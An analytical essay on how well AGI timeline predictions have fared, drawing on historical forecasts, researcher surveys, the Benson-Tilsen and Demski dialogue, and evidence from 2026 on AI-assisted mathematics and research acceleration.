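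Alexander writes that the 2050s no longer seem plausible, but his evidence is mostly other people's forecasts. We can't show that a median of 2053 was too late until AGI arrives, and by a demanding definition it hasn't. We can already say, though, that the forecast's growth rate was wrong.

### Feats that arrived late

The founders of AI made the opposite mistake, on a grander scale. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, begin with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, whose organisers had hoped that ten people could make a significant advance on several basic problems of intelligence in one summer. Later predictions were more specific:

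| Who and when | What they predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer would be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | They could not by 1985, or by 2026 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | Nothing close existed in 1978 |
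| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals still needed more radiologists in 2025 |
| Elon Musk, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | It did not |

(Minsky's prediction appeared in *Life* magazine, which he later said had misquoted him.)

Simon and Minsky made mistaken predictions even though they were leaders of the field. Simon was right that a computer would become chess champion, but it took 40 years instead of ten. Deep Blue's victory also taught people less about general intelligence than he would have hoped, because the machine won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions.

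Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, even said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. His prediction was fairly good about image analysis, as programs have since become very good at finding particular problems in particular kinds of scan. But it was a bad prediction about the job, which also involves choosing which scans to take, combining them with the patient's history and advising other doctors. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

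Self-driving cars can now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but they still depend on people for help. Waymo, the leading American company, carried passengers in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off the traffic lights. According to *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), Waymo's cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays people about 20 dollars a time to do small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

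### Predictions that are easy to win

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 23 well-known people whose dated predictions about AI had failed by August 2026. All but one had expected progress sooner than it came. The list includes only missed deadlines, so it doesn't prove that people overestimate AI. A prediction that AI will do something "by 2020" can fail only by being too optimistic. If AI does it in 2012, the prediction counts as a success, even if the person badly misjudged the pace.

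Brooks mostly makes the opposite kind of prediction, that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens sooner. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dates for self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, most of them in this form, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every entry would have a perfect record so far without giving us any useful information.

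Brooks's predictions were much more informative. He wrote when companies were promising driverless cars within a year or two, and he has been right about them far more often than the companies were. He said that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He also predicted that some things would happen by a given date, which is riskier. He expected sub-orbital tourist flights more than once a week by 2026, and admits that he was too optimistic. In January 2026 he judged that his predictions had held up pretty well overall but had been a little too optimistic, though many people had called them pessimistic in 2018.

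Brooks's best prediction about AI, made in 2018, was that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published the key paper. Language models became famous at the start of that period, and the transformer paper had come out in June 2017. Language models are themselves a kind of deep learning, so a strict marker might not give him full credit. Brooks says he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the exact year.

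Brooks scores his own predictions, and his latest review, from the summer of 2026, shows why this is difficult. He uses the category "hemming and hawing" for achievements that seem to have arrived earlier than he predicted but rely on hidden human help. He predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Many people in San Francisco would say they already use one, but Brooks leaves the question open because remote staff can step in. He also predicted that no such service would cover 50 big cities before 2028. For that one, he agreed to count cars with remote helpers because he expects to be right either way. The 2032 prediction has probably already failed by that looser rule.

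He also marked seven predictions as correct before their dates had passed. He is very likely right about most of them. Waymo, for example, would have to expand from ten cities to 50 in a single year to prove him wrong about taxis. He has judged the mood of the industry less reliably. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his January 2024 warning that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be just around the corner. Spending on AI has grown enormously since then.

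### Always twenty years away

Few people have tracked predictions of AGI itself as carefully as Brooks tracks his own. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were often 50 years apart, and the most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

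Their most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's. It was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a column in the spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so Brooks and Kurzweil each turned up in both groups. Armstrong accepted the correction and sorted the predictions again:

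| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers expected AGI much sooner than other AI researchers did, although there are few predictions from each group. The AGI researchers may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

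Forecasts that always put AGI twenty years away aren't necessarily worthless. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die once a year, waiting for a particular number, would be correct to predict an average wait of twenty years every year until it comes up. By 2012, only 15 of the predictions, a minority, had failed, and a prediction made that year for 15 to 25 years ahead comes due between 2027 and 2037. The repeated figure is more of a problem for anyone who offered it as a precise date.

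Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason for doubting the dates. Experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", progress through hard work and money, from insight. People can predict grind fairly well. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They took its age as a hint that a proof wasn't close, but wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such a problem will be solved.

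### What researchers answer when the question changes

The large surveys of AI researchers avoid the problem of picking out famous predictions, because they ask everyone who published at certain conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the first in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023, the last time with 2,778 respondents. These are the years by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Gap |
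|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The first row contains the 44 and 121 years that Yudkowsky cited in 2017. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it has been about 70 to 100 years later in all three surveys. Even if the order of the questions explains part of the gap, an engineer asked when a half-built bridge would open, and then when cars could cross it, wouldn't give answers decades apart, because the engineer knows what is left to build.

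Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia gave a median of 30 years until AI could do all tasks, and those who had studied in North America gave 74. Both groups read the same papers and went to the same conferences, so the difference probably doesn't come from evidence about AI.

The researchers knew more about particular abilities than about when machines would do everything, a question most of them had never had to consider. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026. Language models could do so by about the end of 2022, so the ten-year forecast was off by about three years. For this task, the researchers could at least describe what success would look like.

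Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, so the researchers had good reason to change their minds. But a well-supported forecast wouldn't have moved so far on one year's news. A person who was 95% sure in 2022 that AGI was at least 30 years off, because most researchers said so, was relying on a forecast that moved by more than a decade the next year.

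The surveys never really supported confidence that AGI is far away. In 2016, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task within nine years, and in 2023 it gave a 10% chance by 2027. Their combined timeline was broad, much like Ben's, but newspapers reported the median.

### Why feats say less about AGI

In recent years, AI has mostly passed tests in language, mathematics and programming sooner than people predicted, but has taken longer than they predicted to drive, handle objects and replace workers. Someone who predicts that no AI will pass a certain written test within five years should expect to be wrong fairly often. The record on tests is only weak evidence that people are underestimating AGI too.

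Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, or how easily a machine can do it by some simpler method. The first impressive tasks that machines master will therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. When AI does one of them earlier than expected, we learn partly that AI is better than we thought and partly that the task was easier. Barnett concluded from the MATH benchmark that its problems were easier than expected. Between about 2021 and 2023, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams moved from 2030 to 2025, while his median date for one that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047.

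Caplan also separates AI's exam performance from its economic effects, so he could be badly wrong about exams and still win the bet he describes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. He bets that by the end of 2044 the world economy will not have reached four times its 2024 size or shrunk to half of it. Quadrupling in 20 years would take growth of about 7.2% a year. Karnofsky stands to win 5,000 dollars or lose 1,000, so the bet favours him if he thinks there is more than a one in six chance of either outcome.

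The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between its participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and how worried they were about risks to humanity by 2100. So we can't simply trust whoever has the best record of predicting what AI could do.

The record of AGI predictions is lopsided because, until AGI arrives, only the predictions that were too early can be proven wrong. Suppose that in 1960 a thousand people each predicted the year AGI would arrive, with five people choosing each year from 1961 to 2160. If AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2026, 330 of them would have been proven wrong, all for expecting it too soon. If it then arrived in 2030, that number would have risen only to 345, and the 650 people who had expected it later would all be proven wrong that year.

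## Is there now a known path to AGI?

When Yudkowsky wrote his essay in 2017, most confident claims about the date of AGI came from people who thought it was far away. By late 2026, many come from people who think it is close and say they know how to get there. Their plan has three parts. First, companies keep scaling, which means training existing kinds of models with more computing power and data. Second, they add reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked, mainly on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs and programs. Third, AI takes over more of AI research as it gets better at programming and running experiments, and it finds whatever is still missing faster than people could.

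Companies are already scaling up models and using reinforcement learning, so nobody has to invent those steps. Handing over the research, however, is a way of looking for missing ideas, and someone can recommend it without knowing what those ideas are or how many remain. A person who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by 2030 therefore needs evidence about how long the search will take, just as Anna needs evidence for giving AGI almost no chance in the next few years.

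### What justifies the extrapolation?

Benson-Tilsen asked for this evidence in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, his 2025 dialogue with Abram Demski. Demski began by giving a 50% to 60% probability that a general intelligence able to keep improving itself rapidly would exist by about 2030. He admitted that his median ranged from a few years to decades away, depending on which colleagues he had talked to most recently.

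Benson-Tilsen tried to write down the argument that he thought people with short timelines were making:

1. AI systems keep succeeding at tasks they couldn't do before.
2. They may still do much worse at truly new or creative tasks.
3. Current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too, because the pattern in step 1 will continue.

He wanted to know what justified the last step. Demski agreed that the gap was real. A language model worked like an interactive textbook when he discussed category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with it, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the theory to something slightly new. Models also gave him plausible proofs of new theorems that turned out to assume what they were meant to prove. Newer models still made these errors, but the errors were harder to spot.

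Demski's first argument for continued progress was that GPT-1 wrote like a child at elementary school in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student a year later. He thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that it wouldn't be odd, because the models learned from text that people had written. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

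Benson-Tilsen also imagined someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon be able to pull a skyscraper. People did later build far more powerful vehicles, but they needed engines. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that current methods will be enough just because scores keep rising. It is a weaker reason to doubt a predicted date for AGI, because someone who extrapolated the power of vehicles might have been roughly right about the future without foreseeing engines. A forecaster can rely on such a trend only if people keep finding new ideas soon enough to sustain it.

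### Two changes of method in four years

Demski's better argument was that they had been. AI companies had twice changed how they trained language models when the old method was running out, and each time they raised the level that models could hope to reach:

| Training method | Turning point | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | GPT-1, 2018 | What people can write in large amounts |
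| Learning from people's ratings of answers | ChatGPT, November 2022 | How well people can judge an answer |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Reasoning models, September 2024 | What a computer can check |

The latest change matters most, because a computer can check a proof that no person could have found.

Demski estimated that such changes happen roughly once every two years, which left time for one or two more before 2030 unless AI sped up the research. If they happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 92%, of at least two 71%, and of at least five 11%. AGI by 2030 would therefore be likely if it required two more changes of this size, and unlikely if it required five. The rate is also very uncertain, because the evidence for it is only two past changes.

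Benson-Tilsen thought Demski was counting the wrong kind of idea. He believed AGI needs ideas that most researchers never have, a lucky one has once, and only an epochal genius has several times. In his view, a better way to train language models would not qualify. Demski replied that fields differ greatly in how much of their progress comes from large insights and how much from small ones, and asked why AI's own history should be the wrong guide to its future.

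Scaling contributed surprisingly little to Demski's forecast. He used an estimate that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, or more than 500-fold in five years. If nothing else changed, he would have given superintelligence at most a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, so most of his probability for the next five years came from methods nobody had yet invented. He also expected the growth in computing power to slow between 2028 and 2030 as companies ran short of money, so his yearly probability fell steeply after that.

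### Fixing problems one at a time

Someone at a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski compared their argument to whack-a-mole, because Benson-Tilsen could always name a shortcoming of language models and Demski could always suggest a fix. After enough of these exchanges, Demski ought to expect shortcomings that neither of them had thought of. To be confident that superintelligence is coming soon, he would need an understanding of intelligence that dealt with all of them in advance.

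Demski answered that researchers can try again whenever they fail, so they can keep solving problems until none are left. This makes eventual success more likely but doesn't help much in predicting when it will come. Ten unforeseen problems would delay AGI by five years if each took six months to solve, or by 30 years if each took three years.

He also argued that researchers only have to fix the problems that keep AI from doing AI research, and AI can then fix the rest. Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the search for the deep ideas, but thought it unlikely to make the search much more than twice as fast. He also doubted that AI companies were looking for those ideas, and if they weren't, working three times faster wouldn't help.

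By the end Demski had lowered his probability from about 50% to about 30%. He still thought that AI might be enough to restart stalled research even if it never produced an original idea. A professor's plan for an AI system can take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI reduced that to a few weeks, researchers could test every neglected idea in the literature. Benson-Tilsen gave a chance below 4% that the companies' current work leads to AGI by 2030, and said he still couldn't reconstruct a case for 30%.

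Demski worried that "creative" would always turn out to mean whatever AI couldn't yet do. Results from the next year and a half test some of what each of them said.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, used his own computer checks to confirm both the original and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after it.

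In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala chose this problem as their example of one that needs insight and not just hard work. It is now difficult to argue that AI can contribute only the hard work. Demski's complaint about circular proofs is also much weaker now in mathematics, because Lean rejects any proof that assumes its own conclusion.

The proof supports Demski's claim that reinforcement learning had raised the limit to whatever a computer can check. We learn less from it about tasks that have no reliable checker like Lean, such as deciding whether a company should enter a new market or whether a line of research is worth five years of work. Alpöge also steered the approach for much of the way. A November 2026 post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but we don't know how far Claude would have got if Alpöge hadn't chosen the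 starting point.

Benson-Tilsen's criterion was interesting new concepts, and a proof this difficult may well contain some. But by early December the proof had been public for only about two weeks, and mathematicians usually need much longer to decide which parts of a proof will be useful elsewhere.

### Scores without a finish line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024.

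The index also shows roughly how much a new training method can add. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text before further training. GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. At 14 points a year, the 22-point difference equals about 19 months of progress. This is good evidence for Demski's view that a change of method can substitute for a lot of scaling.

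But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on that kind of situation. If so, companies are mainly improving the abilities they train for, which looks more like fixing problems one at a time than a general advance.

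Nobody knows what score would amount to AGI. If the record keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will reach about 230 by the end of 2030. We can't tell from the index whether a system that scored 230 could run a large company or would still need help with ordinary office work.

OpenAI's chief scientist prefers a more basic measure, perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that a model gains from pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

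Pachocki published the results for 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the logarithm of the models' perplexity. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecasting model underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

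One possible explanation is that AI has started to find better ways to train AI. A less dramatic one, from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. On this account, the company applied two years of ordinary human research in one model and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit. On METR's fitted lines, the fall between February and November 2026 equalled more than five years of change at the old rate, so two years of delayed progress at that rate would not explain it. But if OpenAI was stuck, the old rate understates how much its researchers had learned, so gw could still be right.

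If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow down again soon. If AI is finding the improvements, the fall may speed up further, and Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Even a steady fall in perplexity would be an incomplete guide to progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's curve, and pointed out that such measurements leave out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 would have looked about the same.

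### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The claim that AI will find the missing ideas depends on how much AI already helps with AI research. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

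*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these numbers.

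If AGI were 20 years away at the old pace of research, working at a constant 1.1 times that pace would bring it to about 18 years, 1.4 times to 14, twice to 10, and 2.9 times to 7. Faster research shortens any timeline, but a forecaster still needs to know how long it would have been at the old pace.

The speed may not stay constant. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. He also lists several ways this could be wrong, including mistaken estimates and bottlenecks that nobody has hit yet. Seeing no bottleneck is some evidence that none is close, but, as Benson-Tilsen warned, seeing no obstacle to building a bridge doesn't give anyone a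 design for one.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

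A 46% success rate is very useful when a person can check the result and take over, but much less useful for a long project that nobody supervises. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would complete it about once in 2,400 attempts. This estimate is too pessimistic, because in practice agents can detect some of their own mistakes and try again. OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", but its target for a full automated researcher was March 2028.

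According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. When its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, the lab attributed this to more computing power and investment.

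AI can write most of a laboratory's code without speeding up its research much. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long, which makes the researcher about 1.8 times as fast. If programming takes a fifth of the time, the same improvement makes the researcher only about 1.2 times as fast, because most of the day goes to choosing experiments, waiting for computers and interpreting results.

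On 29 November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Things may have changed since the October report, or he may have been using the term for any help that AI gives to researchers. Either way, a forecaster who cited Google DeepMind in October as evidence that only other companies were seeing the acceleration should now be less sure.

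These findings are compatible with most of what Benson-Tilsen said in 2025. He allowed that AI might make the companies' current work much faster, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which he didn't think would lead to AGI. The findings are harder to reconcile with the view that AI can't contribute to research until it becomes creative, because METR estimates that it already contributes a great deal.

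### Which abilities are still missing?

People who argued in 2025 that language models lacked something essential had several different things in mind. Some of those claims have fared much worse than others:

| What AI was supposed to lack | Evidence by December 2026 | Does the claim still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving truly new theorems | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | No |
| Working alone for hours | 46% success on two- to four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | Not in general, but AI is unreliable |
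| Coping with unfamiliar environments | 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Mostly not, at least in simple simulated worlds |
| Doing ordinary office work | 41.4% on AutomationBench | Largely |
| Doing housework | Mostly staged demonstrations | Largely |
| Learning from as little data as a person | Little direct evidence | Probably |
| Learning lasting lessons on the job | Little direct evidence | Probably |
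| Coming up with important new concepts | Unclear | Open |

A reader of the dialogue had argued that Benson-Tilsen should have focused on the ability to pursue goals over a long time. Claude had made terrible decisions when it ran a vending machine business, and language models played Pokémon worse than children. The reader said he would change his mind if AI could do realistic software tasks that take a person eight to 16 hours. Early in 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours on METR's own software tasks, though with a very wide margin of error. Anyone who had named long-term goal pursuit as the decisive gap should have shortened their timeline.

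Data efficiency is harder to judge. Demski once thought language models were bound to need far more text than people do. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a person encounters. Some entries matched GPT-2, a model from 2019, and he concluded that the gap was mostly due to a lack of effort. Benson-Tilsen replied that the result showed little because GPT-2 is much worse than a modern model. The Riemann proof and the research figures don't bear on this disagreement, because they show what models can do after training, not how much data the training used.

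The abilities in the upper half of the table mostly involve tasks that a computer can set, repeat and check, as we would expect if reinforcement learning were responsible. This suggests that the next gaps to close will be those for which somebody can build a good automatic test. Much of the disagreement is about whether lasting learning or new concepts can be tested this way.

### People who think an idea is still missing

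Several well-known researchers still think that scaling and reinforcement learning won't be enough, but they disagree about what is missing.

Richard Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models were a dead end. He argued that they learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should predict what will happen and learn from the result. He also thought they lacked real goals and couldn't learn from experience while doing a job. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly addresses this criticism, since it rewards a model for results. But companies normally stop training a model before they release it, so Sutton's demand for learning on the job remains unmet.

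Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, also told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. His list of missing abilities included learning continually, using a computer well and handling images and sound as easily as text. He called these problems difficult but solvable. His list and his view that the problems can be solved come closer to a known path than most accounts of what is missing, though he based the decade on his experience of how long such problems usually take, not on an estimate for each one.

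François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. He has started a company to combine neural networks with a search for short programs. In 2025 he said his estimate for AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five. When his foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%, but by September Astra had reached 62.7% without special help. Chollet doesn't regard any one score as proof of AGI. He has said we will know AGI has arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

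Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict the consequences of actions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit rules and logic. According to Scott Alexander's 2026 post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning, though not language models, while Marcus expects deep learning to supply only some of the insights. Marcus could fairly point out that the Riemann proof relied on the combination he favors, because a neural network wrote it and a program that follows strict logical rules checked it.

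None of these objections is a good reason for extreme confidence that AGI is far away. Karpathy and Chollet both think something important is missing, but both estimated that AGI would take ten years or less. In 2017, people who thought something important was missing usually had long timelines, but by 2025 many no longer did.

### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Alexander's post is about this last point. He supposes for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how long we should expect to wait for whatever replaces them. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and he dates modern deep learning to 2010. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again.

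The rule uses the same formula as the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen proposed, with a power of 1. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of waiting more than three years for another idea as important is 9 ÷ (9 + 3), or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that one arrives within three years.

| The next idea is as big as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
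|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures for the transformer and deep learning, and the others follow from the same formula. He concludes that even someone sure that AGI needs a new paradigm should give that paradigm a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

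This is a good argument against confident long timelines, but it gives little support to confident short ones, since it leaves a 25% chance that another advance as big as the transformer will take more than 27 years. The estimate also depends on how big the missing idea is. Alexander's list of landmarks includes the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers of artificial neurons. If AGI needs an advance as rare as that, the chance of getting it within ten years is only about 14%. Alexander also assumes that one new paradigm will be enough, which Benson-Tilsen would deny.

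A new paradigm also has to mature. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but Alexander argues that companies spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. If somebody finds the right idea in 2030, a company could quickly train a very large model with it. This is one of the stronger replies to Yarrow Bouchard, who thought that a new approach was extremely unlikely to mature within seven years. It works best if the new idea can use the same chips and data, since one that requires robots to learn from years of physical experience would still take time.

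Alexander goes further and suggests a new paradigm might not interrupt progress. As long as scaling works, companies have little reason to bet on something else. If it stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals. He then expects progress to continue from where it left off. He therefore thinks extrapolating current trends is the best way to forecast AI, even if language models fail.

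The change from pure text prediction to reasoning models did go roughly like this. But "a few months" assumes that one of the existing proposals will work. Physicists also had many proposals when they ran into trouble with fusion power. Alexander's extrapolation also doesn't establish how much progress AGI requires, so it could be right about the pace of progress and still be decades wrong about when AGI will arrive.

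### Current forecasts

The forecasts of people who have studied the question still differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different things:

| Who and when | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century |
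| Median superforecaster, same survey | The same | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord, July 2026 | AI could take over the world and has at least doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred |

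The Forecasting Research Institute published its results in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The dates assume that the milestone comes by 2100, so they are earlier than the same people would give without that assumption. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't happen this century, their overall probability reaches 50% only when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which is after 2050 for the median expert. The panel also answered several months before the Riemann proof and METR's assessment, and some members have probably changed their minds since.

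The panel and Kokotajlo must disagree about how fast AI will improve, because their definitions don't explain the gap between their forecasts. Kokotajlo's definition requires AI to match the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while the panel's requires it to beat nine out of ten professionals. His sounds, if anything, harder to meet, yet his median is 17 to 20 years earlier. He seems to have moved his forecast earlier still in response to the evidence of 2026. In his November discussion with Erdil, he gave more than a 50% chance that AI would become more competent than any human expert before 2029.

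Kokotajlo is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, but his earlier forecast, which Ord reproduces in his essay on broad timelines, covered a wide range of dates. He considered 2028 the most likely single year but gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach his bar by then, and about a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. He thought he could describe a plausible path to AGI, but didn't claim to know how long it would take.

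## How should people plan when the date cannot be known?

People argue about AGI timelines partly because they disagree about what to do now. Preparing for AGI could include research on keeping very capable AI under human control, new laws, and agreements between governments. Anna, who gives AGI almost no chance within ten years, can argue that most of this work should wait. Ben, whose timeline is broad, can safely wait only if he expects a clear warning some years before AGI arrives, and Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that nobody would get such a warning.

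### The smoke-filled room

His argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When students sat in groups of three, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, even though the smoke became thick enough to make them cough. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it.

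If each student in a group of three had acted independently, with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, somebody would have reported it in 98% of the groups. Somebody actually reported it in 38%. The usual explanation is that people don't want to look panicky, so they try to appear calm while checking how the others react. Everybody then sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong.

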